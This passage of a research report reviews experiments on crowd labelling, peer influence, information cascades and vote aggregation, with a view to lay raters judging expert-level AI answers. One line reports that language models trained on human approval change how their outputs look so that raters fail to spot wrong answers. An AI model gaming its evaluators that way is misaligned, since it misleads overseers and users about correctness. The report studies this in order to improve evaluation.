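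Majority voting removed many errors when the right type was always available. For example, individual players often chose "cityscape" for paintings that the expert had called landscapes, but the majority never did. Voting helped much less when the right type could be missing, probably because many players then chose the same similar but wrong type. As in the fish game, the kappa of 0.87 partly reflects players' memory of items they had already judged. The players made 5,640 judgements of 125 paintings, so each player judged a typical painting about twice and saw the score each time.

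Some of the remaining disagreements were the expert's mistakes. The expert had labelled a bird's-eye view of Broadway and Wall Street a townscape, but most players called it a cityscape. The vote also put three of the expert's other townscapes in "others": an abstract painting of a bomb store inside a mine, a painting of a carpet merchant in Cairo, and one of Christ entering Jerusalem. Traub and colleagues checked the descriptions of the paintings and sided with the players in all four cases. Players chose "others" even though it never earned the ten points in this version of the game, which had led some players to stop using it.

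These cases show that a single expert's label can be wrong and that a crowd can expose the mistake. They don't show how often the crowd beats the expert, because the researchers examined paintings on which the two disagreed. An error shared by the expert and the crowd would have counted as agreement.

Players failed most clearly on allegories. When the right type was sometimes missing from the options, only 13% of their "allegory" choices matched the expert, which is worse than guessing. Voting raised this to only 20%. An allegory uses figures and actions to stand for an abstract idea, and a player often can't recognise one without the title or some knowledge of the painting's history, neither of which the game provided. By contrast, players agreed with the expert 98% of the time on the easiest pictures of flowers and monkeys.

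Players learned in this game too. When the right type was always shown, their accuracy rose from 56% on their first view of an image to 90% after seven repetitions. On paintings they had never seen, it rose from 44% to 90% after about 250 images. When the right type was sometimes missing, accuracy on new paintings rose from 33% to 60% after about 150 images. Few people played that long, so the later figures describe the most persistent players. Traub and colleagues suggest training people on a complete set of options first and introducing gaps later, which fits the results of the four experienced fish players.

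### Learning from experts and learning from peers

Both games taught players with expert labels and then graded them against the same labels, so a player who learned an expert's mistake would have scored higher for repeating it. Two medical games used stronger standards. Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, collected 144,383 opinions on images of skin lesions, many of which had a diagnosis confirmed by laboratory tests. The most popular answer was right for 78.1% of images, compared with 74.7% for the average dermatologist with at least ten years' experience. This again compares a pooled answer with individual experts, and many users of the app were medical students or planned to study medicine. *Crowdsourcing enables robust cell annotation for breast cancer pathology* (2026) studied *Tilly*, a game about labelling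 cells in breast cancer tissue. It compared experts and non-experts with labels from a laboratory technique that stains particular proteins, and reports that the non-expert crowd was effective.

Developers who want ratings of expert-level AI outputs often have no such labels to teach with, so they need to know whether raters can learn from one another. In *Fish4label*, a short paper about the fish game's software, He, van Ossenbruggen and de Vries (2013) describe an alternative score based on peers, which is the percentage of other players who chose the same label. They warn that when an image has few labels, one person's mistake can move this score a lot and bias later players. They suggest starting with labels from software, or from people who play without feedback. They left testing how well players learn from peer scores to future work.

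*Learning from the Crowd* (Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison on a different task. About 240 online workers used photographs of 20 meals to mark whether each ingredient was a source of protein, fat, carbohydrate or fibre. They did five meals without help, ten with one of several kinds of feedback, and five more without help. At the start, their answers matched a dietitian's 76% of the time.

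| Feedback on the middle ten meals | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| Dietitian's answers and explanations | +7.5 |
| All the answers peers gave, with their frequencies | +3.0 |
| Peers' most popular answer | +1.6 |
| Peers' majority verdict on the worker's own answer | −0.2 |
| The same verdict, with the split of votes | −0.4 |

Only the dietitian's feedback clearly helped. The 3.0-point gain from seeing the full range of peers' answers was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.02), but would not be after a standard correction for testing six groups. A gain is still plausible, because workers mostly went wrong by leaving nutrients out, such as giving only fibre for avocado, which also contains fat, and seeing several incomplete answers could remind them of what they had missed. The single most popular answer was poor feedback because it was fully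 correct for only 27 of the 60 combinations of meal and ingredient.

The verdicts are closer to what AI raters produce, and workers learned nothing from them. Individual workers judged other people's answers correctly 70% of the time, and pooling five workers' judgments raised this to 81%. Feedback that was wrong about one time in five apparently wasn't reliable enough to learn from, or perhaps workers couldn't tell from a bare "correct" or "incorrect" what to do differently. The dietitian also explained the right answers, which may account for some of the difference between expert and peer feedback.

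People may learn more from peers selected for accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction* (Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues, 2018) had 196 Japanese crowdworkers match photographs of birds to one of four similar species. After answering, half saw the answer of a worker from the top 20% and could change their own, while the other half could only reconsider. Seeing the top worker's answer made workers more accurate on the same question, but reconsidering alone had no effect. After 56 such questions, the workers who had seen top workers' answers also scored slightly better on a final test taken without help.

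The final result is less certain than the immediate improvement, because the researchers excluded workers who scored 25% or less on the middle or final test, which removed slightly more people from one group than the other (14 against 12). More importantly, they picked the top workers using known answers, so a developer without known answers would need another way to find those workers.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tried a harder task, attributing paintings to one of four famous artists. Workers initially got about 36% right. Some were then shown the correct answer and others a random one. The correct answer improved workers' revised choices, though some may have just copied it, and a random answer made no difference. On later tests without help, the two groups did not differ significantly. In an extended version of the study, *Empirical Study on Effects of Self-Correction in Crowdsourced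 Microtasks* (2021), Obayashi, Morita and colleagues found no lasting benefit on other, similar tasks.

Peer scoring may also work by making people try harder. *Enhancing reliability using peer consistency evaluation in human computation* (Huang and Fu, 2013) reports experiments suggesting that judging workers by their agreement with one another could produce better work than judging them against known answers. Merely telling workers that their answers would become the standard for others also improved performance. Extra effort helps when people can find the right answer but haven't bothered to, but lack of effort is only part of the problem with judging expert-level AI outputs.

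Some projects already use peer comparison without relying on an expert label for every score. In FishSpotter, a browser game by PEBL, a small British marine non-profit, players name the species in an underwater clip and then see how their answer compares with everyone else's. When enough players agree, PEBL uses their consensus to correct its own reference labels. Players answer each clip before seeing other answers, so they can't copy them. But they also learn from the crowd's answers on earlier clips, so if many players pick up the same mistake, their consensus could add it to the reference labels. PEBL's description doesn't report a test of whether this happens. An experiment with bumblebee photographs, described in the next section, compared ways of letting volunteers see one another's answers.

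### Experts' and novices' tags on Flickr

Open tagging can show what non-experts contribute when they use their own words, whereas matching games limit players to options that someone else has chosen. In *Leveraging User Diversity to Harvest Knowledge on the Social Web*, Kang and Lerman (2011) studied how 7,121 Flickr users with an interest in nature photography arranged their photos in folders. One user might file "jumping spider" under "spiders" and "spiders" under "arachnids", while another puts "spiders" straight under "bugs". Kang and Lerman combined thousands of these arrangements into larger trees of concepts.

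The researchers did not know who had formal training, so they treated users as experts if their folders formed detailed, consistent hierarchies and avoided vague names like "misc". Three people picked out clear examples by hand, and software trained on these found 66 experts. The researchers then built trees for 31 topics, either treating everyone equally or adding more of the experts' folders and giving those folders twice the usual weight.

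Giving experts more weight made the trees more accurate. Five human judges accepted 68% of the sampled branches, up from 45% when everyone was weighted equally. With equal weights, "Christmas" appeared under "Africa" because some people had spent their Christmas holidays there. With more weight on experts, it moved under "holiday". The trees' overlap score with the categories of the Open Directory Project, a web directory edited by volunteers, also rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

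Part of this improvement follows from how experts were defined, since people chosen for tidy, detailed folders will naturally help to build tidy, detailed trees, whether or not they know much about animals. The result is better evidence for giving some contributors more weight than for the value of training. Mistakes in choosing the experts had little effect, since the trees got only slightly worse when the researchers moved up to half of the experts' extra weight to random novices.

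The novices made the trees broader. Experts contributed less than 10% of the concepts on average, so a tree built from their folders alone would have covered far less, though their contribution was still about ten times their share of the users. The broader trees also included popular mistakes. Many people file spiders under insects, for example, which is wrong in biology but useful to know when searching for photos of spiders. How people use a word is part of the right answer for a search engine, but it doesn't make a claim about a drug interaction correct.

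### What carries over to grading AI text

The fish and painting games worked largely because players could see the evidence. They could compare the shape and markings of two fish, and members of the same species usually look alike. True statements have no common appearance, and "these drugs can interact" is almost identical as text to "these drugs do not interact". A rater who had read a hundred correct medical answers would learn what a correct answer tends to sound like, but a wrong answer can sound the same. Grading such answers is more like recognising an allegory, which requires knowledge that neither the picture nor voting can supply.

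Matching also requires someone to prepare the options. A biologist can list the species that live on a reef and find a picture of each, but nobody can list in advance every possible answer to an open question about medicine or law. The closest equivalent is a reference answer, which also requires an expert's work beforehand. Matching does suit some smaller checks on a technical answer, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited source.

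The missing-option results apply more directly to rating AI answers. When both answers are wrong, a rater who has to choose between them is in the same position as a player whose shortlist lacks the right species. Adding a "neither is correct" option would let the rater say so. But new players in the fish game did worse when the right species was missing, even though they had an "others" button, so the option alone may not be enough. Choosing it correctly should also earn as much credit as any other correct choice, since some players in the painting game stopped using "others" when they noticed that it wasn't rewarded.

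Training raters with expert labels on a small sample is also worth testing, but it would probably help less than it did in the games. The games repeated the same few dozen species or subject types, so each piece of feedback helped with later images. Learning that one pair of drugs interacts doesn't help a rater much with the next pair. Raters might do better at learning recurring kinds of error, such as references to works that don't exist, but this is uncertain because Obayashi and colleagues found no transfer between similar tasks.

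Finally, unlike the fish that players label, language models trained on human approval can change how their outputs look in response to raters' labels, as Wen and colleagues found. The cues that raters learn from one version of a model may therefore stop working on the next.

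## What happens when raters see how their peers judged?

Raters who see their peers' judgements tend to move towards them. Whether this makes them more accurate depends largely on what they see. In one experiment, volunteers who could read other people's reasons corrected many of their own mistakes. In another, paid workers who saw only how many people had chosen each label became less accurate than workers who saw nothing. Neither experiment used AI outputs. The closest experiment that used them showed a peer's verdict beside an AI system's verdict on the same film review, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

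### Four ways to show peers' answers

BeeWatch, a British citizen science website, asks volunteers to identify the bumblebees in photographs sent in by other members, choosing from 22 species. Some species are easy to identify, but others differ only in details such as the width of a yellow band or whether the hind legs have pollen baskets. Up to ten volunteers identify each photo independently, and the site accepts a species once enough of them agree. If they don't, a bumblebee expert has to identify the bee. In *Consensus Building in On-Line Citizen Science*, Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2022) tested whether volunteers would do better on these difficult photos if they could see some information about one another's answers.

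The researchers randomly chose 72 photos from 497 that had failed to reach the threshold. They invited the 114 people who had identified any of the 72 to look at them again, and 61 took part. Each photo came with one of four displays:

- **Vote distribution:** a pie chart of the species that volunteers had chosen.
- **Track records:** a list of all ten identifications, with icons showing how many photos each anonymous volunteer had identified before and how often they had been right. The top rating of three stars meant more than 55% of the time.
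- **Comments:** the names of the other species that volunteers had chosen, and a box where people could explain their identification and read other people's explanations.
- **Feature comparison:** text written by software about how the volunteer's species differs from each of the others' choices. The details came from BeeWatch's identification key, so this display contained expert knowledge, and peers only determined which species it covered.

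Volunteers could keep their answer or reopen the photo, which then appeared next to the display and the identification guide. The researchers compared the volunteers' first and final answers with an expert's label. In 256 of the 373 responses, the volunteer kept the original answer without reopening the photo.

| Display | Responses | Answers changed | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Net gain in correct answers |
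|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote distribution | 94 | 23 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Track records | 96 | 31 | 12.5 | 12 |
| Comments | 91 | 26 | 18.6 | 17 |
| Feature comparison | 92 | 24 | 11.9 | 11 |

The paper reports the gains as percentages without saying whether they are percentage points. They almost certainly are, because each gain matches a whole number of answers, such as 12 out of 96, given that the paper cuts off decimals instead of rounding them. If so, overall accuracy rose from about 46% to 58%.

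Volunteers changed similar numbers of answers after seeing the pie chart (23) and the comments (26), but the net gain was four correct answers with the pie chart and 17 with the comments. The pie chart gave people no way to tell whether the majority was right. One volunteer who saw it wrote, "I can't be sure so not going to change my view". The comments pointed out features that others could look for in the photo. One explained that the bee must be a cuckoo bumblebee because it had no pollen baskets. Another argued that the insect was a red mason bee, which isn't a bumblebee, and a second volunteer agreed. Votes couldn't have conveyed this because the red mason bee wasn't among the site's 22 species.

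### When the earlier majority was wrong

Sharma and colleagues grouped the photos by how the ten volunteers had originally voted. At least five volunteers had chosen the correct species for 36 photos, and at least five had chosen the same wrong species for 16. No species had received five votes for the remaining 20.

Seeing track records helped volunteers only on photos where the majority was already right. Accuracy on those photos rose by about 24 percentage points, and all 12 net corrections came from them. On the other photos, volunteers who saw track records introduced as many errors as they corrected. Comments and feature comparisons improved accuracy in all three groups.

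Showing volunteers their peers' answers hardly strengthened wrong majorities. Across all four displays, the share of volunteers choosing the most popular species rose from 63.4% to 75.9% when the majority had been right, and from 62.9% to 63.9% when it had been wrong. Some volunteers who saw track records said they checked the photo again and noticed a feature they had missed, such as a buff edge on a white tail. Sharma and colleagues think the identification key limited blind copying, and warn that people may conform more on sites without one. A lay rater judging an answer about drug interactions usually has nothing like a key, so the track-record result may overstate the benefit in that case.

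Volunteers also never reopened 105 of the 201 answers that were wrong at the start, so peer information couldn't help correct them. The reason they gave for most of the 105 was that their identification was correct.

The ranking of the four displays is provisional. The overall difference between them was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and only 17 to 21 responses per display were for photos with a wrong majority. The displays differed significantly for photos with a correct majority and for those with no majority, but their effects did not vary significantly with the type of majority. The analysis also did not model differences between individual volunteers, who each gave about six responses on average, so a few people who were especially good at using comments could have influenced the result.

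More importantly, no group looked at the photos again without peer information, so some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt. One volunteer who had seen the pie chart said "the second look has helped me come to a decision". But everyone could take a second look, so the second look doesn't explain why some displays did better than others. In the bird experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, reconsidering alone had no effect. The 4.2-point gain with the pie chart is probably a rough upper limit on what a second look contributed here, unless the chart itself misled people.

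It's also hard to say how much the comments display helped because people read the comments. The first volunteer to open a photo had none to read, and two of the 18 photos in this group never received any. Writing a comment requires people to say which features they are relying on, so they might notice a mistake without help from peers.

Finally, the experiment excluded the most widely shared errors. If enough volunteers had agreed on the wrong species, the site would have accepted it and the photo would not have been among the 497. The results show how people judge when the crowd is divided, and they may find it harder to overrule a confident majority that is wrong.

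### Vote counts without reasons

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested how vote counts affect judgments in a standard search-engine research task. Paid workers read a topic description and a document, then marked the document as relevant or not. Eickhoff compared their answers with expert labels from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

To measure the bandwagon effect, Eickhoff first showed workers made-up counts of how many out of ten earlier workers had judged a document relevant. He varied the count from zero to ten across 300 pairs of topics and documents, half of them relevant. The higher the count, the more often workers chose "relevant", whether or not the document was. Low counts discouraged workers from choosing "relevant" somewhat less strongly than high counts encouraged it, and counts of four to six had little effect.

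Accuracy fell from 80% to 76% when Eickhoff showed workers the true earlier votes, even though real votes contain some information. In a larger test of 4,500 pairs, 500 from each of nine yearly sets of documents, accuracy was 69% with votes visible and 79% without them. The table averages the yearly results for each kind of document.

| Documents | Accuracy, votes hidden | Accuracy, votes shown | Difference (points) |
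|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (2 sets) | 84.0% | 72.5% | −11.5 |
| News articles (4 sets) | 82.3% | 68.5% | −13.8 |
| Medical journal articles (3 sets) | 72.7% | 65.7% | −7.0 |

The medical set is the closest to this report's subject, because workers had to decide whether a journal article full of technical terms was relevant to a summary of a patient's case. They were less accurate on these articles even without seeing votes. Almost all of the seven-point loss came from the 2015 set, where accuracy fell from 79% to 60%. In the other two years it fell by one point, which was not statistically significant. Votes did no harm in those years, but they didn't help workers with the difficult material.

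Eickhoff attributes the loss in individual accuracy to workers following early mistakes, but this can't be the whole explanation. A worker who copies an earlier vote will be right as often as the person who cast it, so copying would leave the average worker's accuracy unchanged, although it would make a majority vote less useful. Workers may also have read less carefully once they had a number to go by, but the experiment can't confirm this.

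The errors carried over into systems trained on the labels. Eickhoff trained two kinds of search-ranking system, much as developers train a reward model on people's ratings. Both ranked documents less accurately when the labels came from workers who had seen votes, although for one system the difference on the medical articles was tiny. The other system, a neural network, did worse on all three kinds of document than a standard formula that needs no training labels.

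These results look worse than those for the bumblebee pie chart, which at least didn't reduce accuracy. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. BeeWatch volunteers had already given an independent answer, had an identification key and were interested in bees. Eickhoff's workers earned three cents per label and saw the votes before making up their minds.

### A guess can anchor the rater too

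People can also hold too firmly to a guess of their own. In Eickhoff's anchoring experiment, workers first labeled a document without seeing it. They saw only the topic and three facts that revealed almost nothing about relevance: the document's age, its length and a random number called "k-Index". They were right 49% of the time, as expected from guessing. They then saw the document and could change their answer.

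Accuracy rose only to 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw all the same information at once. Workers who saw the document first and the three facts afterwards did as well as those who saw everything together. The lower accuracy therefore came from workers sticking to guesses they had no reason to trust. Raters who have to choose between the two drug answers before looking anything up might likewise become less willing to accept good evidence or a peer's correct label.

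People who reuse crowd labels may not know that the labels contain such effects. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) reviewed three years of papers from HCOMP, a crowdsourcing conference. They concluded that cognitive biases may often have affected the workers, but that researchers typically didn't consider these biases as a source of poor data. Their 12-item checklist is meant to help researchers avoid triggering the biases and describe the limits of their data.

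### Why reasons can do more than votes

Suppose a rater chooses answer A, which says that Paxlovid and verapamil don't interact, and then learns that seven of nine peers chose answer B. The rater can see from the count which answer is popular but can't use it to check whether that answer is right. Peers' track records help the rater decide whom to trust, but a developer needs some known answers to calculate them, and a peer with a good record can still be wrong about this question. If a peer comments that Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil in the body, the rater can look up that specific claim.

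*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) provides further evidence that reasons help. In one of its tasks, workers read a sentence and decided whether it supported a claim, such as that a person had lived in a certain place. An earlier system, MicroTalk, asked workers to justify their answer, then showed them a counter-argument that another worker had written in advance and let them reconsider. That raised individual accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. Cicero instead put two workers with opposing answers into a live chat, which raised accuracy by 16.7 points. On a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

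In a live chat, people can respond to their partner's specific mistake, which a counter-argument written in advance may miss. Chen and colleagues found in early trials that workers were more convincing when they referred to the task guidelines, so the researchers rewrote the guidelines for the sentence task as five rules with short names that were easy to cite. Workers had to pass a training course before taking part.

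These conditions favour discussion. The sentence and the rules contained what workers needed to settle the disagreement, so whoever had the right answer could usually point to evidence for it. Two lay people arguing about the drug question would have no such evidence in front of them, and the more confident or articulate one might win. They could look for a reliable source together, but none of these experiments tested that. Live chat is also expensive, because some workers have to wait for a partner to come online.

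Reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether AI answers were correct, and they accepted more answers when they saw the AI's reasoning or its explanations. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave points both for and against.

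Those explanations came from an AI system, but a one-sided set of peer comments could have a similar effect, especially if most raters made the same mistake for the same reason. Showing the best comment on each side seems safer than showing those with the most votes, though this needs testing on technical answers.

### A peer's verdict beside an AI's verdict

No published experiment seems to have shown lay raters other people's ratings of an expert-level AI answer. The closest is *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), in which online workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model suggested a label for every review, and some workers also saw one peer's label. These workers were in effect using a peer label to check an AI output, but the output was a single word and the task required no specialist knowledge.

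Lu and colleagues had 34 workers label 20 reviews without seeing the AI's labels, which were correct for 15 of the reviews. From these workers, they chose three groups of peers, who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% and 30% of reviews. They then randomly assigned 428 new workers to see the AI's labels either alone or with those from one group of peers.

Peer labels made workers less likely to accept incorrect AI labels, but also more likely to reject correct ones. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The next table shows the probability that a typical worker accepted the AI's label, calculated from the study's regression estimates. The ranges cover the three groups of peers.

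| What the worker saw | AI label correct | AI label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI label only | 87% | 79% |
| AI label and a peer who agreed | 83–84% | 64–71% |
| AI label and a peer who disagreed | 67–73% | 49–59% |

A peer's disagreement made workers doubt the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Doubt was somewhat more common when the AI was wrong, but correct AI labels outnumbered wrong ones three to one, so the extra rejections of correct labels cancelled out the benefit of catching wrong ones. Showing peer judgments could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong output is much more serious than rejecting a correct one, as with medical advice.

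Surprisingly, workers were also less likely to accept a wrong AI label when the peer agreed with it. Perhaps seeing a second opinion reminded them that the AI might be mistaken. Workers who saw peers from the two groups that disagreed most with the AI spent longer on each review.

Some peers' poor judgments may partly explain the disappointing result. Lu and colleagues chose peers by how often they agreed with the AI rather than how often they were right. A peer who agreed with this AI on only 30% of the reviews could have been right about at most 55% of them, little better than a coin toss. The middle group could have been right about at most 75%, no better than the AI.

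Workers also seem to have read very little. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, yet the median worker finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. That helps explain why people who saw only the AI's label accepted so many wrong ones. The study therefore mostly shows how hurried workers combine two cues. This may be realistic for paid rating, but it is weaker evidence about people who try to check an answer.

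A second experiment with 516 workers used the same peer labels, but some workers were told that the labels came from another AI model. The stated source did not significantly affect reliance or accuracy, so workers were apparently responding to the label itself. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI's label alone.

Lu and colleagues ran a third experiment with 336 workers. Some saw only the AI's labels, while the others could also ask for a peer's label. Across everyone who had this option, the results were much like those of the earlier experiments. Among workers who asked at least once, false acceptance fell without an increase in wrong rejections, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. This suggests that people may have some sense of when they need help. But the workers chose whether to ask, so those who did may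 have been more careful to begin with, even though the researchers compared them with similar workers who had no access to peer labels.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) ran a similar test with language models in place of human raters. The models saw peers' answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around common misconceptions. Another language model scored from 0 to 1 how strongly each model endorsed a falsehood. The average was 0.14 with no peer answers, 0.09 when all the peers were right and 0.33 when all were wrong. A mixture of right and wrong peers gave 0.17, slightly worse than having no peers.

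Some peers also had labels presenting them as authorities. When all the peers were wrong, these labels raised the average score from 0.26 to 0.40, but they made almost no difference when the peers were right or divided. People may respond differently. The bumblebee volunteers didn't become less accurate overall when they saw track records beside a wrong majority, though they could check what they saw against an identification key.

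## Should raters judge before or after they see the others?

Raters should record their own judgement before they see the others'. Seeing earlier labels can make each rater more accurate but the group's vote less accurate, because people who follow one another stop adding information. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders on expert-level AI outputs, so the case for judging first rests on arithmetic and on experiments in which people estimated quantities or assessed patients.

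### Nine raters and one answer

Suppose nine raters have to decide whether an AI answer is correct. Each would be right 60% of the time alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), summed over k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73

C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of nine. The nine raters' vote is right about 73% of the time. With 101 raters it would be right about 98% of the time, and a very large group would almost always be right.

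Suppose raters judge one at a time and see every earlier label. Each rater counts their own view along with the earlier labels and picks the label with more support, following their own view if there is a tie. If one label leads by one, a rater who disagrees creates a tie and so still reports their own view. Once a label leads by two, a rater who disagrees is outnumbered and goes along with it. Every later rater then gives that same label whatever they think, so their labels provide no information about their own views.

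We can calculate how often the raters lock in the right label by taking them in pairs. Starting from a tie, the next two raters are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise they split, the count is tied again, and the next pair faces the same odds. The locked-in label is therefore right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, however many raters follow.

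When raters judge in turn, the later ones are right nearly 69% of the time instead of 60%. But the majority vote is less accurate, because the raters now share their mistakes. Almost everyone is wrong on about three answers in ten, whereas the mistakes of raters who judge alone are scattered across all the answers and usually outvoted.

The sequential votes also look far more reliable than they are. If nine raters judged alone, about 1% of votes would be unanimous, and about 97% of those would be right. If they judged in turn, 52% of votes would be unanimous, because the rest follow once the first two agree. Only 69% of those unanimous votes would be right. A developer who saw nine matching labels and didn't know the raters had judged in turn would be much too confident in them.

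Raters who see earlier labels can form what economists call an information cascade. Each rater sensibly relies on the labels already given, so their own label gives the next rater no new information. This can happen even if the raters are not gullible or eager to fit in. *A simple model of herd behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A theory of fads, fashion, custom, and cultural change as informational cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the theory. Anderson and Holt tested it in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) by showing each participant a ball drawn from one of two urns and having them announce in turn which urn they thought it was. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early announcements leaned one way.

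### When most raters would be wrong

The arithmetic reverses if an answer is wrong but persuasive. In the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters correctly judged only 30% to 35% of the wrong outputs after the models were trained. The table assumes a slightly higher figure, with each rater right 40% of the time, and compares this case with the earlier one.

| How the nine raters work | Average rater (60% alone) | Majority (60% alone) | Average rater (40% alone) | Majority (40% alone) |
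|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges alone | 60% | 73% | 40% | 27% |
| In turn, seeing earlier labels | 65% | 69% | 35% | 31% |

When independent raters are each right only 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the vote worse, and the vote of a very large group would almost always be wrong. Judging in turn lowers the average rater's accuracy to 35%, but the vote is right slightly more often than with independent raters, at 31%, because if the first two raters happen to pick the right label, the rest can follow them. This is a poor reason to choose sequential rating, since the vote would still be wrong more than two thirds of the time.

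Some experimental evidence supports separating answers that mislead people from answers that are merely hard. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, laboratory groups exchanged answers anonymously using a version of the Delphi method, which pools opinions over several rounds. The paper defines a question's trickiness as the likelihood that people answer it confidently but wrongly. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on trickiness, and most of the learning came from people who were willing to say they were undecided. A lay rater convinced by a fluent but wrong medical answer is also confidently wrong, and so may learn little from peers.

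### Right on average but slow to settle

Raters in a cascade follow the crowd completely once it leads by two. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, analysed a milder kind of influence, in which each rater gives some weight to earlier ratings. They had recommendation systems in mind, but the model fits any series of yes-or-no ratings:

P(nth rating is "yes") = λₙ × p + (1 − λₙ) × (share of earlier ratings that were "yes")

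Here p is the share of people who would say "yes" if they had seen no other ratings, and λₙ (lambda) is the weight that the nth rater gives to their own opinion. This weight is 1 for the first rater, who has nobody to follow, and never rises as more people rate.

This influence doesn't bias the average. The first rating has an expected value of p. The second is a mixture of p and the first rating, so its expected value is also p, and the same reasoning applies to every later rating. If researchers repeated the whole process many times with new raters, the results would average out at p.

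A developer only gets one run, though, and its share of "yes" ratings may never settle at p. In the most extreme case, everyone after the first rater copies the crowd. If p is 70%, a run has a 70% chance of being all "yes" and a 30% chance of being all "no". The average across many runs is 70%, but no single run reaches that figure, and collecting more ratings doesn't help.

Knyazev and Oosterhuis proved more generally that the average can converge on p only if the sum λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + … grows without limit. If the weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the sum of their squares never exceeds about 1.64, so the average does not converge on p. Earlier work had shown that it does converge if the weights never fall below some fixed level above zero. Simulations with p = 0.4 showed that this can still take a very long time.

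| Influence of the crowd | Ratings needed to get within 0.05 of p | Within 0.01 of p |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than 300 | About 8,000 |
| Weak (weight on own opinion falls to 0.6) | More than 1,000 | More than 33,000 |
| Strong (falls to 0.1) | More than 1,000,000 | Not reached |

The thresholds refer to the range that contained 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. Developers don't collect a thousand ratings of one AI answer, so even weak influence among raters leaves them with a noisier estimate than they would expect from the number of raters.

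Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. Knyazev and Oosterhuis tried three corrections. With the exact weights known, all three helped against strong influence, although two were initially noisier than the plain average. Much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers had to estimate the weights from other ratings, and they concluded that the problem remains open.

This model differs from rating AI answers in two ways. First, p is what people would say unaided, so ratings that converge on p may converge on a mistake. Second, the model leaves individual accuracy unchanged on average, whereas accuracy rose in the cascade example and fell in Eickhoff's experiment with visible votes. Accuracy rises in a cascade because raters follow the majority, which is right more often than a randomly chosen peer.

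### The dispute over numerical estimates

The results of experiments on numerical estimates appear to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students at ETH Zurich answer six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and estimated each answer five times. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for getting close to the truth, but not for agreeing with others.

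When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up further from the middle of the group's estimates, so a range around the middle had to include roughly one more person's estimate on each side to contain it. Yet students who had seen other estimates became more confident than those who had not. If raters of AI answers behave similarly, a rise in their confidence after seeing their peers' judgments would not be evidence that they had become more accurate.

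But individual students probably did improve. An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem connects the two levels:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. If three people guess 80, 90 and 130 when the truth is 100, their average is right, although each person is wrong. If they then see the average and move halfway towards it, their guesses become 90, 95 and 115. Everyone is now closer to the truth, but the group's average hasn't changed.

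Becker applied this reasoning to the Zurich results in the dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018). If diversity fell and the group's error stayed the same, individual error must have fallen. Simon Farrell had already reanalysed the students' data in 2011 and found that it had. The same pattern appears in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, where groups of six estimated proportions. The median individual error was 11.9 before they saw the others' answers, 10.0 after one exchange and 9.8 after two, so almost all of the reduction came from the first exchange.

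The Zurich experiment may also have given students a poor signal. Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which reduces the pull of very large guesses, but showed students the ordinary average because it is easier to understand. When students guessed the number of murders, a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary average to 838. The geometric mean was 174, and the true figure was 198.

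### Networks with and without a centre

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that groups can improve too, depending on who sees whose answers. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered alone, then revised twice. In decentralised networks of 40 people, each person saw the average answer of four others. In centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. Control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

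The table shows how far the group's average was from the truth, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers so that different questions are on the same scale.

| Group | Before | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person's answer pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person's answer pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
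| No peer information | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the decentralised networks, the group's average improved in 12 of the 13 trials. Individual error fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control groups. The centralised networks did not reliably improve, because the result depended on which way the central person moved the average.

If everyone in a decentralised network gave the same weight to their neighbours, the group's average should have stayed roughly where it was. It improved because people with better first answers tended to change them less. A simple model shows how this works:

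revised answer = a × own answer + (1 − a) × neighbours' average

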